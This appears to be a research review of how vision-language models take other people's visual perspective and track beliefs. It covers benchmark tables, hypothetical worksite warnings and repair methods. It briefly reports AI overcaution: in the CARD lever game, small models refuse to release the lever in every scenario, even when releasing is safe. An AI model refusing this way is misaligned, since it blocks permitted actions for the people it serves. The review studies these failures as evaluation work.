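Comparing the frames fairly requires asking about the same picture in both. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) did this in *SpinBench* with pairs of photographs showing a person before and after turning their head. They asked which way the person had turned from the viewer's perspective and, in a separate question, from the person's own. They tested 43 models on these questions and many other spatial tasks.

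They also showed models pictures of objects on a table and asked how the objects would be arranged from behind the scene or from one side. In some versions, the prompt stated where the objects were in the original view. These are the percentages of correct answers, converted from scores that Zhang and colleagues had adjusted for guessing, so they may be off by a point:

| | Head turn, viewer's frame | Head turn, person's frame | Objects from behind | Objects from the side | Objects from the side, arrangement stated |
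|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 17 | 100 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 78 | 97 | 69 | 77 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 52 | 97 | 67 | 68 |
| People | 63 | 81 | 98 | 95 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the turn almost perfectly, but when asked to answer from the person's perspective, it answered from the viewer's 83 percent of the time and was correct only 17 percent of the time. GPT-5 did about equally well from both perspectives, so not all large models have this bias.

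The people in the study scored higher in the person's frame than in the viewer's, where they scored 63 percent. That is low enough to suggest that some of them found the viewer's-frame question ambiguous. A model's score in either frame may therefore depend partly on how it interpreted the wording.

The questions about objects produced the same pattern of high and low scores as the rotating figure. From the back of the scene, near and far change places, and all three models were almost always right. From the side, near and far become left and right. If one object is near the camera and another is far away, someone looking from the left side of the scene sees the far one on their left. A simple swap doesn't give that answer, and the models dropped to between 58 and 69 percent, while people stayed at about 95 percent.

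Stating the arrangement in words helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but all three models remained far behind people. The models didn't have to extract the stated arrangement from the picture, so the remaining errors must come from working out the new view. Zhang and colleagues gave models two objects to choose from, which is easier than answering without options. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) similarly points out that tests such as SpinBench supply the relevant images or the candidate views.

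### Missing ability or wrong default

Models may make these errors because they cannot work out a scene from another position, or because they default to the camera's view even though they can. A clear reminder of whose view matters might be enough to correct the default, but a model that lacks the ability would need added geometry or training.

Some errors plainly come from using the wrong frame of reference by default. Nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about the head turn would have been correct in a different frame. o4-mini could swap left and right for a figure in a room but did not do so for a director behind a shelf. In FlipSet, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got half of the rotations right on their own but only a third of the monkey questions.

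The FlipSet camera-view answers support this explanation less than they appear to, because a model that couldn't rotate the characters would probably also fall back on what it had read. Rotation scores near chance suggest that many of the models couldn't rotate them.

The results for side views suggest that models lack the ability to work out how things look from another position. In SpinBench, the question named the new viewpoint and sometimes stated the arrangement, which left little reason to answer in the wrong frame of reference, yet models still made many errors. The same is true of Li and colleagues' question about standing at a bookshelf. Leonard and colleagues reminded GPT-4o in the prompt to use the person's perspective and explained how, but this helped only at 180 degrees.

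The explanations seem to apply at different angles. When the other person is directly opposite, many models can swap left and right, and their mistakes often come from not doing so. When the person is side-on, most of the models tested had no reliable method. o4-mini scored a little above guessing in the middle ranges, which suggests that this ability can be partial. Li and colleagues found that training can add much of it, at least for questions like those in the training set. A small model's score on their test rose from 36 to 82 percent.

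Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, and their developers don't publish enough about how the models work to show whether they take another person's perspective. Tests of newer models should include people seen from the side, because without them a model could score perfectly using only the mirror rule.

### A warning that names the wrong side

In a hypothetical example, a worker stands 12 metres from a site camera, facing the left edge of the picture. A truck enters from the right edge, behind the worker, and drives across the picture, centred on a line 10 metres from the camera. The truck is 2.5 metres wide, so it will miss the worker by 75 centimetres, which is uncomfortably close.

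The worker's left side is towards the camera, so the truck will pass on their left, but in the picture the truck is to the right of the worker. A model that copies the picture outputs "Truck on your right, step left." A model with the mirror rule produces the same warning, because the rule doesn't swap left and right when the worker isn't facing the camera. The worker steps one metre left, towards the camera, and is now 11 metres from it and in the truck's path.

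The same words would have been correct if the worker had been facing the right edge of the picture. Their right side would have been towards the camera, and a step to the left would have taken them further from the truck. A site manager who tried the system with someone facing that way would have seen it work.

None of the tests in this section measured what people do after a warning. The worker might look round before moving, or the driver might brake. A system could also avoid the problem by saying only "Truck behind you", though this wouldn't tell the worker which way to step. o4-mini could tell front from behind for 82 to 84 percent of the side-on figures in Test 1, compared with 63 to 66 percent for left and right in Test 2.

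## Model tests of what a person knows and expects

A worker who can't see a machine may still know it is running because they walked past it a minute ago. Another worker may look straight at the machine and wrongly believe it is off. Judging either case takes theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people see, know, believe and want.

Models usually do better when asked directly what someone sees or knows than when they have to take it into account unprompted, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the task is worded.

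### Nine models and a hidden block

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested nine models on 12 scenes of their Director Task, asking in separate prompts which blocks the director could see and which block to move. The director wanted the largest block in some scenes and the smallest in others. A further, two-step prompt asked first about visibility and then about the move. Each model answered each prompt three times per scene, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the number of scenes out of 12:

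| Model | Names the blocks the director sees | Moves the right block | Moves the hidden block | Two-step: names the blocks | Two-step: moves the right block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
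| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

On average, the models named the visible blocks correctly 71.3 percent of the time but chose the right block to move only 12.0 percent of the time. They made the egocentric error of choosing the hidden block 77.8 percent of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was right in every scene, made almost all the correct choices. The other eight models together were right once in 96 attempts. The average gap between naming and choosing was 59 percentage points, compared with about 44 for adults in the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite.

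The two-step prompt raised the average rate of moving the right block to 59.3 percent, and helped Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 most. GPT-5.5, Qwen, Grok and Kimi each moved the right block exactly as often as they named the visible blocks correctly, as would happen if they based the move on the answer they had just given.

Claude Opus 4.7 didn't benefit in the same way. It named the visible blocks correctly in eight scenes but moved the correct block in only two, so at least six correct reports were followed by a wrong move. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret because its visibility score fell from 10 to 3 when both questions were in one prompt, so it had few correct reports to act on.

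### What the controls rule out

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they couldn't compare the blocks or follow the instruction. They gave seven of the models the same scenes without the partition, and again with the director on the model's own side of the table. The director can see every block in both versions, so the correct choice is the largest or smallest block in the picture, depending on the request. All seven models got at least 11 of 12 right.

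Those scores show that the models could compare sizes and follow the request, but not that they considered the director's view. A model that ignored that view and applied "largest" or "smallest" to every block in the picture would pass both controls and fail every scene in the main test. Six of the seven models came close to that result.

Adding a fourth block made little difference to the main result. Gemini 3.0 Pro still got all 12 scenes right, Grok improved from 0 to 3, and the other five stayed at 0. The number of blocks to compare is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty. But Claude Sonnet's score with the two-step prompt dropped from 10 to 5, so the extra step does not reliably fix the problem.

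In the version with the director on the model's side, Claude Opus 4.7 also made errors when there was a partition. It named the visible blocks correctly in only 7 of 12 scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. It may have treated the partition as blocking the director's view even when the partition was behind the blocks. A model that made this mistake when judging safety would assume that pallets anywhere near a worker hide the truck from the worker.

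Twelve scenes are enough to distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 10, but not a score of 8 from a score of 10. A score of 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 98 percent, and repeating each prompt three times doesn't add new scenes.

### Reasoning, wording and the hidden block

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning rescues several models, but they are referring to the two-step prompt. They didn't compare the same model with its built-in reasoning on and off, so their results can't show what reasoning alone would do.

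Guo and colleagues let every model reason at a medium setting, and the errors nearly disappeared for most of them. They asked about each of 160 scenes five times. When the prompt contained only the request to move a block, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7 percent of replies. One of the five was GPT-5.5, which had chosen the hidden block in 10 of Zhang and colleagues' 12 scenes. Reasoning may explain the improvement, but the scenes and wording also differed, and Guo and colleagues numbered the blocks, whereas Zhang and colleagues had asked for colours.

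Also asking what the director could see made the six models worse by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. Asking how many blocks were on the table had little effect, so the cause wasn't simply having to answer two questions. GPT-6 Astra, which was tested only with the visibility question included, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

The written reasoning of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests what went wrong. After the visibility question, it chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases its reasoning included the fact that the director couldn't see that block. It often took "the largest block" to mean the largest of all the blocks on the table, rather than the largest one the director could see.

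Changes in wording support this explanation. The six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 percentage points less often when asked which number the director wanted moved instead of which number they would move. When the prompt stated that the director neither knew about the hidden block nor referred to it, fewer than 1 percent of replies gave a correct report but still chose that block.

A correct report followed by a wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use another person's view, because the model may have interpreted an ambiguous request differently from the tester. Prunty and colleagues reduced this ambiguity in their own Director Task by having the director add "from my point of view", but the older models they tested still often chose hidden items.

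The ambiguity also limits what Director Task results can predict about safety judgments. A model that fails the task because of the wording might still judge correctly whether a truck will hit a worker, because that doesn't depend on what anyone means by "the largest".

### Keeping track of what someone has seen

In the Director Task, everything the model needs is in one picture. In everyday life, people remember things they can no longer see and miss changes that happen when they aren't looking. Yin and colleagues built SpatialToM to test whether models can keep track of what a person remembers and what they have missed. The model receives pictures or video from the viewpoint of one simulated person, the observer, who watches a partner move around a home.

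The benchmark has 1,172 questions in three tiers. The 502 perception questions cover what the partner can see and from where. The 530 cognition questions cover what the partner knows or believes. One type is about which objects the partner remembers but can no longer see. In another, the partner is collecting every bottle of beer they find, so if they check a refrigerator and leave empty-handed, the model should infer that they believe it contained no beer. The 140 action questions require the model to use such inferences, for instance to direct the partner to a doorway.

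These are the percentages of correct answers when the models answered directly. The averages give each type of question equal weight:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception, average** | 74 | 67 | 50 |
| **Cognition, average** | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| What the partner has seen | 42 | 61 | 36 |
| What the partner's search reveals | 88 | 96 | 82 |
| What the partner believes after an object moves | 43 | 23 | 20 |
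| **Action, average** | 58 | 59 | 49 |
| What the partner thinks the observer knows | 38 | 41 | 28 |
| **All 14 types of question** | 65 | 62 | 47 |

SpatialToM had no published scores for newer models at the start of December 2026. On a sample of 70 questions, people scored 94 percent and the three models scored 71, 61 and 53 percent. The people tested were the paper's own authors, so others might find the questions harder.

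The models were good at working out what a search revealed but poor at tracking a partner's beliefs after something moved. On the belief question, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing among its five options.

In these questions, the partner first sees two identical objects in different places, such as a bottle on each of two desks. The observer then moves one of them while the partner sees all, some or none of the move. If the partner sees nothing, they should still believe both bottles are where they were. If they miss the pickup but see a bottle put down, they know one has moved but not which, so the correct answer is that they are uncertain.

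Yin and colleagues also had the models write a running summary of the video that separated what the observer knew from what the partner knew. This raised Gemini's score on the belief questions from 43 to 71 percent, but Astra's fell from 23 to 21 percent. The summaries could preserve early mistakes, such as wrongly recording that the partner had seen an object. Writing them also took extra model calls, so the format of the summaries may not account for all of Gemini's gain.

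### A complete record of events

The written record that Yin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra in place of the video also listed every action with its time. It didn't include who had seen what, so the model still had to infer that. On 280 questions, 20 of each type, its score rose from 61.1 to 87.1 percent.

Astra's score rose from 65 to 100 percent on directing a partner, and from 45 to 90 percent on what the partner thinks the observer knows. On the belief questions, it rose only from 25 to 45 percent, or from 5 to 9 correct answers out of 20.

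Most of the remaining belief errors came on questions where the partner couldn't tell where the object was. There were 14 such questions out of 20, and Astra got only 5 of them right. On the other 9, it said the partner held a definite belief that the partner had no way of forming. It got 4 of the 6 remaining questions right.

But Astra was not overconfident in general. In another type of question, it had to decide which of two objects a partner meant, when the partner's time away might rule one out. Astra answered "unsure" to all 20, although 10 had a definite answer. The two results suggest that it has trouble telling when the evidence settles what someone knows, though 20 questions of each type are too few for a precise estimate.

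### Predicting a partner's choice and ignoring it

Every SpatialToM question prompts the model to think about the partner. Yin and colleagues also used a planning task to test whether GPT-6 Astra would do so without being prompted.

Two objects are in separate cabinets. The observer knows where both objects are, but the partner has seen only one. Each person must fetch one object, at the same time and without talking. The prompt states that the partner will go to the object they saw, so the observer should go to the other cabinet. The partner sees a different object in each of the two videos.

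In separate prompts, Astra correctly located both objects and predicted where the partner would go in each video. But when asked for the observer's plan, it chose the same cabinet both times. This was correct in one video, but in the other the plan would have had both people go to the same place.

This is one scenario with two videos, and nobody carried out the plans in the simulator. The result illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how common it is.

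Larger studies have also found a gap between stating what others know and acting on it. *EnactToM* (2026) scores both on the same 300 household tasks and reports that models can often do the first while still failing to coordinate with others. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models for 200 trials each. Most models failed to give their partners coherent nonverbal signals, and when the signals were clear, the partners often failed to act on them. Some of that gap may therefore come from poor signalling rather than a failure to use beliefs.

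The gap also appears when models judge danger. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) gave 12 models control of a simulated robot and instructions such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When asked, ten of them judged more than 87 percent of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused to act in more than 70 percent of the trials. The invented Model D from earlier would be a similar case, because it correctly judged what the worker could see but warned regardless.

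### A lever that can trap a partner

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for the gap. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may represent what the other person believes without this affecting the action it chooses. Testing the last explanation requires examining the model's internal representations.

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, did this with a game on a grid. Two agents each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, while a third, the traveller, walks through both gates. If an agent releases its lever too early, the gate closes and traps the traveller. The agents can see only five squares away, so some can see their gate and others can't. An agent should release its lever only after seeing the traveller pass. In some scenarios the traveller never passes.

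The main tests used four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. When asked whether the agent should release the lever, all four answered "no" in every scenario. They therefore never trapped the traveller, but they were wrong whenever releasing the lever was safe. As with the judge that warns every worker, their answers did not depend on what anyone could see.

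The models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, did contain information about what the agent had seen. Majumdar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations, and the classifiers could tell true statements about what the agent saw from false ones with 78 to 94 percent accuracy.

They then changed the activations to see which answers would follow. For an activation z, the change was:

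z → z + ασu

Here u is the direction the classifier learned, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α is either 10 or −10. For one of the lever-holders, switching the sign of α changed 15 to 41 percent of the answers about what the agent saw, depending on the model, but at most 6 percent of the answers about releasing the lever. Majumdar and colleagues concluded that the models represent the agent's belief but don't use it when choosing an action.

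The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it. It counted only changes of answer, so it would miss a model becoming less sure of "no" without switching to "yes". The classifiers may also have learned to recognise true statements in general rather than what the agent saw. A model with 32 billion parameters also answered "no" every time, but nobody has run the test on the leading commercial models, whose activations aren't public.

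### Safety warnings and reminders to look

Majumdar and colleagues also tried 12 versions of the prompt. In one, they warned the model that a wrong action might trap the traveller permanently. In another, they told it to work out what the agent could see before answering, and explained that an agent more than five squares from its gate couldn't see who crossed. In others, they gave it a rule to follow or worked examples. To pass, a model had to be right more than half the time both when the agent could see the gate and when it couldn't.

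Neither the safety warning nor the reminder about what the agent could see solved the problem. At most 5 of the 192 combinations of prompt, model and role passed. The safety warning's failure is not surprising, because the models were already refusing to release the lever, and a warning about releasing it too early gives them another reason to refuse.

A prompt that stated in numbers how bad each outcome would be had more effect in one case. With that prompt, Gemma 4 was right 70 percent of the time when one of the lever-holders could see its gate and 86 percent when it couldn't. Always answering "no" would have scored 33 and 100 percent. Gemma must therefore have chosen to release the lever in at least 37 percent of the scenarios where the agent could see, compared with 14 percent where it couldn't. This looks like a partial success, although Majumdar and colleagues don't count it as using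 the agent's belief. It also suggests that a safety prompt should state how bad a needless refusal would be, as well as how bad an accident would be.

### A worker who left before the machine started

In a hypothetical example, a packing machine is off when a worker leaves it at 10:00. A colleague turns it on at 10:02. The machine has an arm that moves once a minute and is otherwise still. At 10:05 the worker comes back and reaches inside to remove a torn box.

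The worker can see the machine clearly, so a model that considers only sight would assume the worker knows about the danger. But the worker believes the machine is off and expects the arm to stay still. A picture taken at 10:05 can't show this, because it would look the same if the worker had seen the colleague turn the machine on.

Yin and colleagues' rules for updating beliefs can be adapted to this case:

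| What the worker saw | What the worker believes | Warning needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague turning the machine on | It is on | No |
| Nothing after 10:00 | It is off | Yes |
| The arm moving, on the way back | It is on | No |
| The colleague starting one of two machines, without seeing which | One of them is on | Yes |

The worker may also have talked to the colleague on the way back, out of range of the camera. The judge then has to estimate the chance, p, that the worker knows. If the worker reaches in for 30 seconds, the chance that the arm moves during that time is 0.5. With the same invented figures as in the truck example, the worker avoids harm with a chance of 0.9 if they know and 0.2 if they don't. The risk is then:

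0.05p + 0.40(1 − p)

This is above the warning threshold of 0.2 whenever p is below 0.57, so the judge should warn unless it puts the chance that the worker knows at 57 percent or higher. A model that treats "may have heard" as "knows" would not warn. GPT-6 Astra often made a similar mistake by attributing to partners definite beliefs they couldn't have formed.

*EmToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be an earlier version of *EnactToM*, gives a household example of the same reasoning. A package arrives after one roommate has left, and the other realises that the absent roommate doesn't know about it and sends a text. *EmToM* reports that leading models fail at tasks that require this step.

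A fair test for the packing machine would use two videos with the same ending. In one, the worker leaves before the colleague turns the machine on. In the other, the worker sees the colleague turn it on and then leaves. Only the order of events differs, so the difference between the two warning rates is the awareness effect. Both videos are necessary because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, models sometimes attribute a false belief to a person whose belief is true, just because the scene resembles a well-known false-belief test.

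### Expecting what happens next

The worker at the packing machine expects the wrong thing because they are wrong about the present. SpatialToM includes a few questions of this kind. The partner sees an object in one place and turns away, and the observer moves it. The model has to predict which way the partner will turn to fetch it, and the correct answer is towards the old place. Yin and colleagues score these questions together with others about directions, so the score for predicting the partner's mistake is unknown. The combined scores were 67 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 65 for GPT-6 Astra and 52 for Claude Opus 5.5.

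A person near a robot also has beliefs about where the robot is, which affect where they expect it to go. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) asked models where one person would think another was, including when the first person was facing away and could only hear the other. A Gemini model asked directly was right 34 percent of the time, little better than guessing among three or four directions. A system that first worked out which way the person was facing and then reasoned about what they could see or hear reached about 50 percent. But the answers used for scoring came from an existing dataset of directions, so they probably record where the other person really was, which someone listening for footsteps behind them may get wrong.

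Other expectations don't depend on missing information. For example, a worker may wrongly believe that an approaching driver will stop at the barrier. SpatialToM states the rule that the partner follows, such as taking the nearest bottle they have seen, so models don't have to judge what people usually do. CARD's questions are about what an agent should do, not what that agent expects the others to do.

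None of these tests includes a person who sees and knows everything relevant but is wrong about what a driver or machine will do next. Such a test would be harder to build than one that hides a block behind a partition. A video can show whether a worker could see a truck, but someone would have to ask the worker whether they expected it to stop.

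## Attempts to repair perspective taking

To work out which side of a worker a truck is on, a model has to recover the layout of the site from the picture, rotate that layout to match the direction the worker faces, and use the result in its answer. Researchers have tried to repair each of these steps, and their attempts also help show which step fails. If a model stops making an error when given the layout, it probably couldn't recover the layout by itself, but if the error persists, a later step is failing.

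### Rebuilding the scene around the person

*Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (Lee, Je and colleagues, 2025) moved the turning step out of the model. In its method, Abstract Perspective Change, Qwen2.5-VL first lists the objects relevant to the question. Other programs find each object in the picture, estimate its distance and work out which way it faces. Qwen2.5-VL then identifies the person whose view the question is about, and a program recalculates every position relative to that person, as in the worked example of the worker and the truck.

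Finally, the model answers the question again with the mention of perspective removed. It receives either the new coordinates or a simple drawing of the scene from the person's position, with a coloured cube for each object. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Question | Model alone | With coordinates | With drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes: left or right? | 43 | 89 | 90 |
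| Rendered scenes: visible? | 51 | 71 | 90 |
| Rendered scenes: which object does the viewer face? | 43 | 62 | 88 |
| Photographs: left or right? | 35 | 72 | 73 |
| Photographs: visible? | 45 | 63 | 67 |
| Photographs: which object does the viewer face? | 53 | 61 | 66 |

An answer counted only if the model gave it with the options in every order, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

The method also worked when the viewer was side-on to the camera, where the mirror rule fails. Ordinary models were nearly perfect at judging left and right in rendered scenes when the viewer faced the same way as the camera, but they got much worse as the viewer turned. With the drawing, accuracy stayed high at all 20 angles tested.

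Qwen2.5-VL answered questions about visibility in rendered scenes far better from the drawing than from the coordinates, although both came from the same reconstruction. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to simple logical errors that the model made with the numbers, so it had trouble using a layout even after a program had turned it to the right viewpoint. They attribute the lower visibility scores on photographs to errors in the estimated positions and facing directions.

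An object that counts as "visible" here may still be blocked from view. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that the drawing leaves out objects behind the viewer and any object the question doesn't mention. If someone asked whether a worker could see a truck, the drawing would omit a stack of pallets blocking the worker's view, and the model would probably answer "yes".

Allocentric Perceiver, which Wang and colleagues released in February 2026, uses similar steps. It can combine several photographs of a scene, and it uses a separate program to estimate which way a person's head is facing. If the question is about someone "standing at the table facing the door", it treats the direction from the table to the door as forward. It then gives the model a written list of positions, distances and sizes instead of the picture.

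This raised four models' average scores on person-centred and object-centred questions by 8 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o scored highest, rising from 40 to 51 percent correct. Guessing would score 34 percent.

A wrong head direction can't explain all of those errors. On questions that specify both where to stand and what to face, GPT-4o improved only from 29 to 37 percent. The system must often have misplaced the objects, or the model must have misread the list.

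Wang and colleagues had also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the questions with no picture and no list. Its accuracy fell by 15 points on camera-frame questions but rose by 1 point on the other questions. They concluded that the picture interferes with taking another viewpoint. A 1-point rise is weak evidence of that, but it suggests the model got almost nothing useful from the picture for those questions.

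A more literal repair is to generate a realistic image of what the person would see. When Lee and colleagues did this with ViewCrafter, the model answered only 28 percent of left-or-right questions about photographs correctly. The generated views were noisy and often failed to preserve the original scene. *AnyCamVLA* (2026), which uses generated views to help robots work when their cameras have been moved, reports that the method can fail when the new viewpoint is far from the camera or large areas are hidden. Both conditions are likely when a worker faces the camera from across a site, because the worker sees sides of objects that the camera can't.

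### Supplying the correct layout

The reconstructions in those systems contained errors, so the results can't show how well a model would do with a perfect layout. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested this with rendered pictures of coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. The models judged whether statements about the objects were true, for example that a pink cube would fit through the gap between two other objects.

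For half of the statements, a simple measurement on the picture gives the wrong answer. In one picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits. A safety judge faces the same problem when deciding whether a truck will fit between a worker and a wall.

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the gap in points between statements where the picture is a good guide and those where it misleads:

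| Input | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 86, gap 21 | 78.5, gap 35 | 82, gap 25 |
| Picture and depth map | 87, gap 13 | 79, gap 30 | 80, gap 21 |
| Picture and written depths | 89, gap 18 | 89, gap 16 | 84, gap 18 |
| Picture and top-down map | 93, gap 4 | 93, gap 5 | 92, gap 5 |
| Picture and ground coordinates | 96, gap 5 | 94, gap 4 | 93, gap 5 |

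When given coordinates and an exact definition of each relation instead of a picture, all three models got 99 to 100 percent right. They could reason about the layout but couldn't reliably recover it from the picture. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra had done better on questions about visibility when given a full written record of a simulated home.

Asking a model to draw its own map is unlikely to solve the problem. GPT-5.5's maps kept only 61 percent of the true depth relative to width, the same as copying the objects' positions from the picture, while Claude Opus 5.5's kept 83 percent. Even an accurate map doesn't help every model. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 70 percent with the picture alone and 66 percent with the map added.

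CueClash contains no people, so it doesn't test whether models can rotate a layout to someone else's viewpoint. A site map would also have to show which way the worker faces, and the model would still have to work out the worker's left and right. In SpinBench, models often got side views wrong even when the question stated the arrangement.

### Showing the model which way a body faces

Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, trained a model to work out for itself which way a person is facing. They added new tokens, the units of a model's input and output, to LLaVA-1.5-13B. With "embodiment tokens", the model outputs the positions of the person's shoulders and hips in the picture, then chooses one of eight facing directions. With "rotation tokens", it outputs the positions of the person and the object, then chooses one of ten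 directions.

The scores below are percentages, averaged over prompts with and without written reasoning:

| Questions | Before training | Embodiment tokens | Rotation tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered figure, facing roughly the camera's way | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Rendered figure, facing roughly the opposite way | 0 | 95 | 80 |
| Person in a photograph, facing roughly the camera's way | 80–83 | 58 | 65 |
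| Person in a photograph, facing roughly the opposite way | 14 | 86 | 91 |

Training nearly eliminated the camera-frame answers, but it also made the model worse at questions about photographs where the camera's left and right were correct. The size of this loss is uncertain because the photograph set had only about 45 questions, and few were of this kind.

Most of the gain seems to come from training the model to work out orientation before it answers, and the new tokens themselves may not matter much. When Leonard and Murray trained the model on the same information in ordinary words, it scored 83 to 88 percent on the rendered figures, compared with 90 to 95 percent with tokens. On the photographs, the model did slightly better with words than with embodiment tokens.

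Leonard and Murray also looked for signs that the model represented a figure's orientation before training. They found units whose activity differed between figures facing the same way as the camera and figures facing the opposite way, and changed smoothly as the figure turned. They concluded that the untrained model already had some information about orientation, but that the information wasn't organised in a usable way.

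That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. They counted a unit if its difference passed a significance threshold of 0.05, which about one unit in twenty would do by chance. They also didn't alter the units to see whether the answers changed.

A model may learn little more than the mirror rule from the embodiment tokens. In training, a person counts as facing the same way as the camera if their right shoulder is further right in the picture than their left, and as facing the opposite way otherwise. A model that relied only on this distinction could still give the wrong warning to the worker standing side-on to the camera in the earlier example.

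In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a method better suited to side views. They trained Qwen3.5 models to mark a person's front, left and up directions, which a program then draws as axes on the picture. The model looks at the marked picture before it answers. Disturbing the axes lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that the model uses them, but also means that badly drawn axes can produce a wrong answer. To preserve accuracy on questions that don't need another viewpoint, about a fifth of the first-stage training examples taught the model to leave the picture unmarked.

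### Instructions that don't say whose left

Chen and colleagues trained AlloEgo-VLM (August 2026) to handle questions and instructions that don't name a frame of reference. They used about 4,000 pictures, with questions such as "Where is the plant?" and answers that gave its position in both the observer's frame and a nearby object's. Before this training, the models they tested left the frame unstated in at least 95 percent of their answers.

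GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its score from 4.5 to 8.2 in the observer's frame and from 2.7 to 6.3 in the object's own frame. In the object's frame, a long prompt explaining the frames helped much less than training, raising the score only to 4.2.

Chen and colleagues then put the model in a simulated robot and gave it instructions that didn't name a frame. The robot succeeded if it chose the correct object and came within 1.5 metres of it. For objects with a front, the intended left and right were the object's own. Each scenario had 10 trials:

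| Object or person in the instruction | Qwen2.5-VL | With long prompt | AlloEgo-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with no front | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Chair facing the robot | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Chair facing left | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Human figure facing the robot | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Overall success rose from 57 to 78 percent, but nearly all the gain came from furniture that faced the robot. With the human figure, the most relevant case for safety, the robot still failed in 6 of 10 trials. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to strong backlighting and the body's complex shape.

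The wheelchair result shows a drawback similar to the one in Leonard and Murray's photographs. When an object faces away from the robot, its left and right match the robot's own, so the untrained model succeeded without changing viewpoint. The trained model shifted viewpoint anyway, sometimes incorrectly. Tests of a repair therefore need to include cases the model already handled correctly.

### A separate record of what each person witnessed

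None of these repairs would help with the worker who left the packing machine before a colleague switched it on, because a system would have to remember who witnessed which events. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIP-ToM, a method that keeps a separate record for each person. An event goes into someone's record only if they saw it, heard it or did it themselves. If a colleague told the worker that the machine was on, the worker's record would list this as something the colleague said, not as a fact. PIP-ToM then uses the records to adjust how strongly it favours each possible answer.

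To find out how much the separate records mattered, Liao and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 50 stories. In each story, a person sees an object in one place, and someone then moves it to one of two other places, either in the person's view or out of it. The language model in every version of the system was GPT-4o. These are the percentages of correct answers about where the person believes the object is:

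| | Move out of view | Move in view | All four versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-ToM without separate records | 22 | 100 | 12 |
| Full PIP-ToM | 99 | 98 | 96 |

Both systems always had the object's real location. Without separate records, the system gave 78 wrong answers about moves the person hadn't seen, and every one was the object's real location, so it was treating its own information as the person's belief. GPT-4o alone got 57 percent of all the belief questions right, and PIP-ToM without the records got 61 percent, so the records account for nearly all of the improvement on this test.

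They mattered less on existing benchmarks, where many questions don't depend on an unseen event. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 95 to 87 percent on one set of household scenes and from 93 to 89 percent on another.

But PIP-ToM starts from a list of events and who had access to each one. A camera system would have to work out both from video, and Liao and colleagues haven't tested how well their method works when the list contains mistakes. Gemini 4 Argon's visibility score on SpatialToM was 82 percent. If a system judged whether a worker saw an event with that accuracy, and a decision depended on two such judgements with independent errors, both would be right only 67 percent of the time.

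### What a building site would have to supply

To use the geometric repairs, a site system needs the positions of the worker, the vehicles and anything that could block the worker's view, as well as the directions the worker's body and head are facing.

An error in the worker's estimated facing direction causes an equal error in the relative bearing. In the earlier side-on example, the truck approaches from behind along a line 2 metres to the worker's left. At 20 metres back, it is only about 6 degrees to the left of directly behind the worker. If the system misjudges the worker's direction by more than that, it may put the truck on the right. Using the point where the truck will pass closest would be safer, because that point is 90 degrees to the worker's left, but the system would then have to predict the truck's path.

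Camera position matters too. If a camera is 5 metres above flat ground, a system can calculate the distance to a worker's feet from their angle below the horizontal:

distance = 5 / tan(angle)

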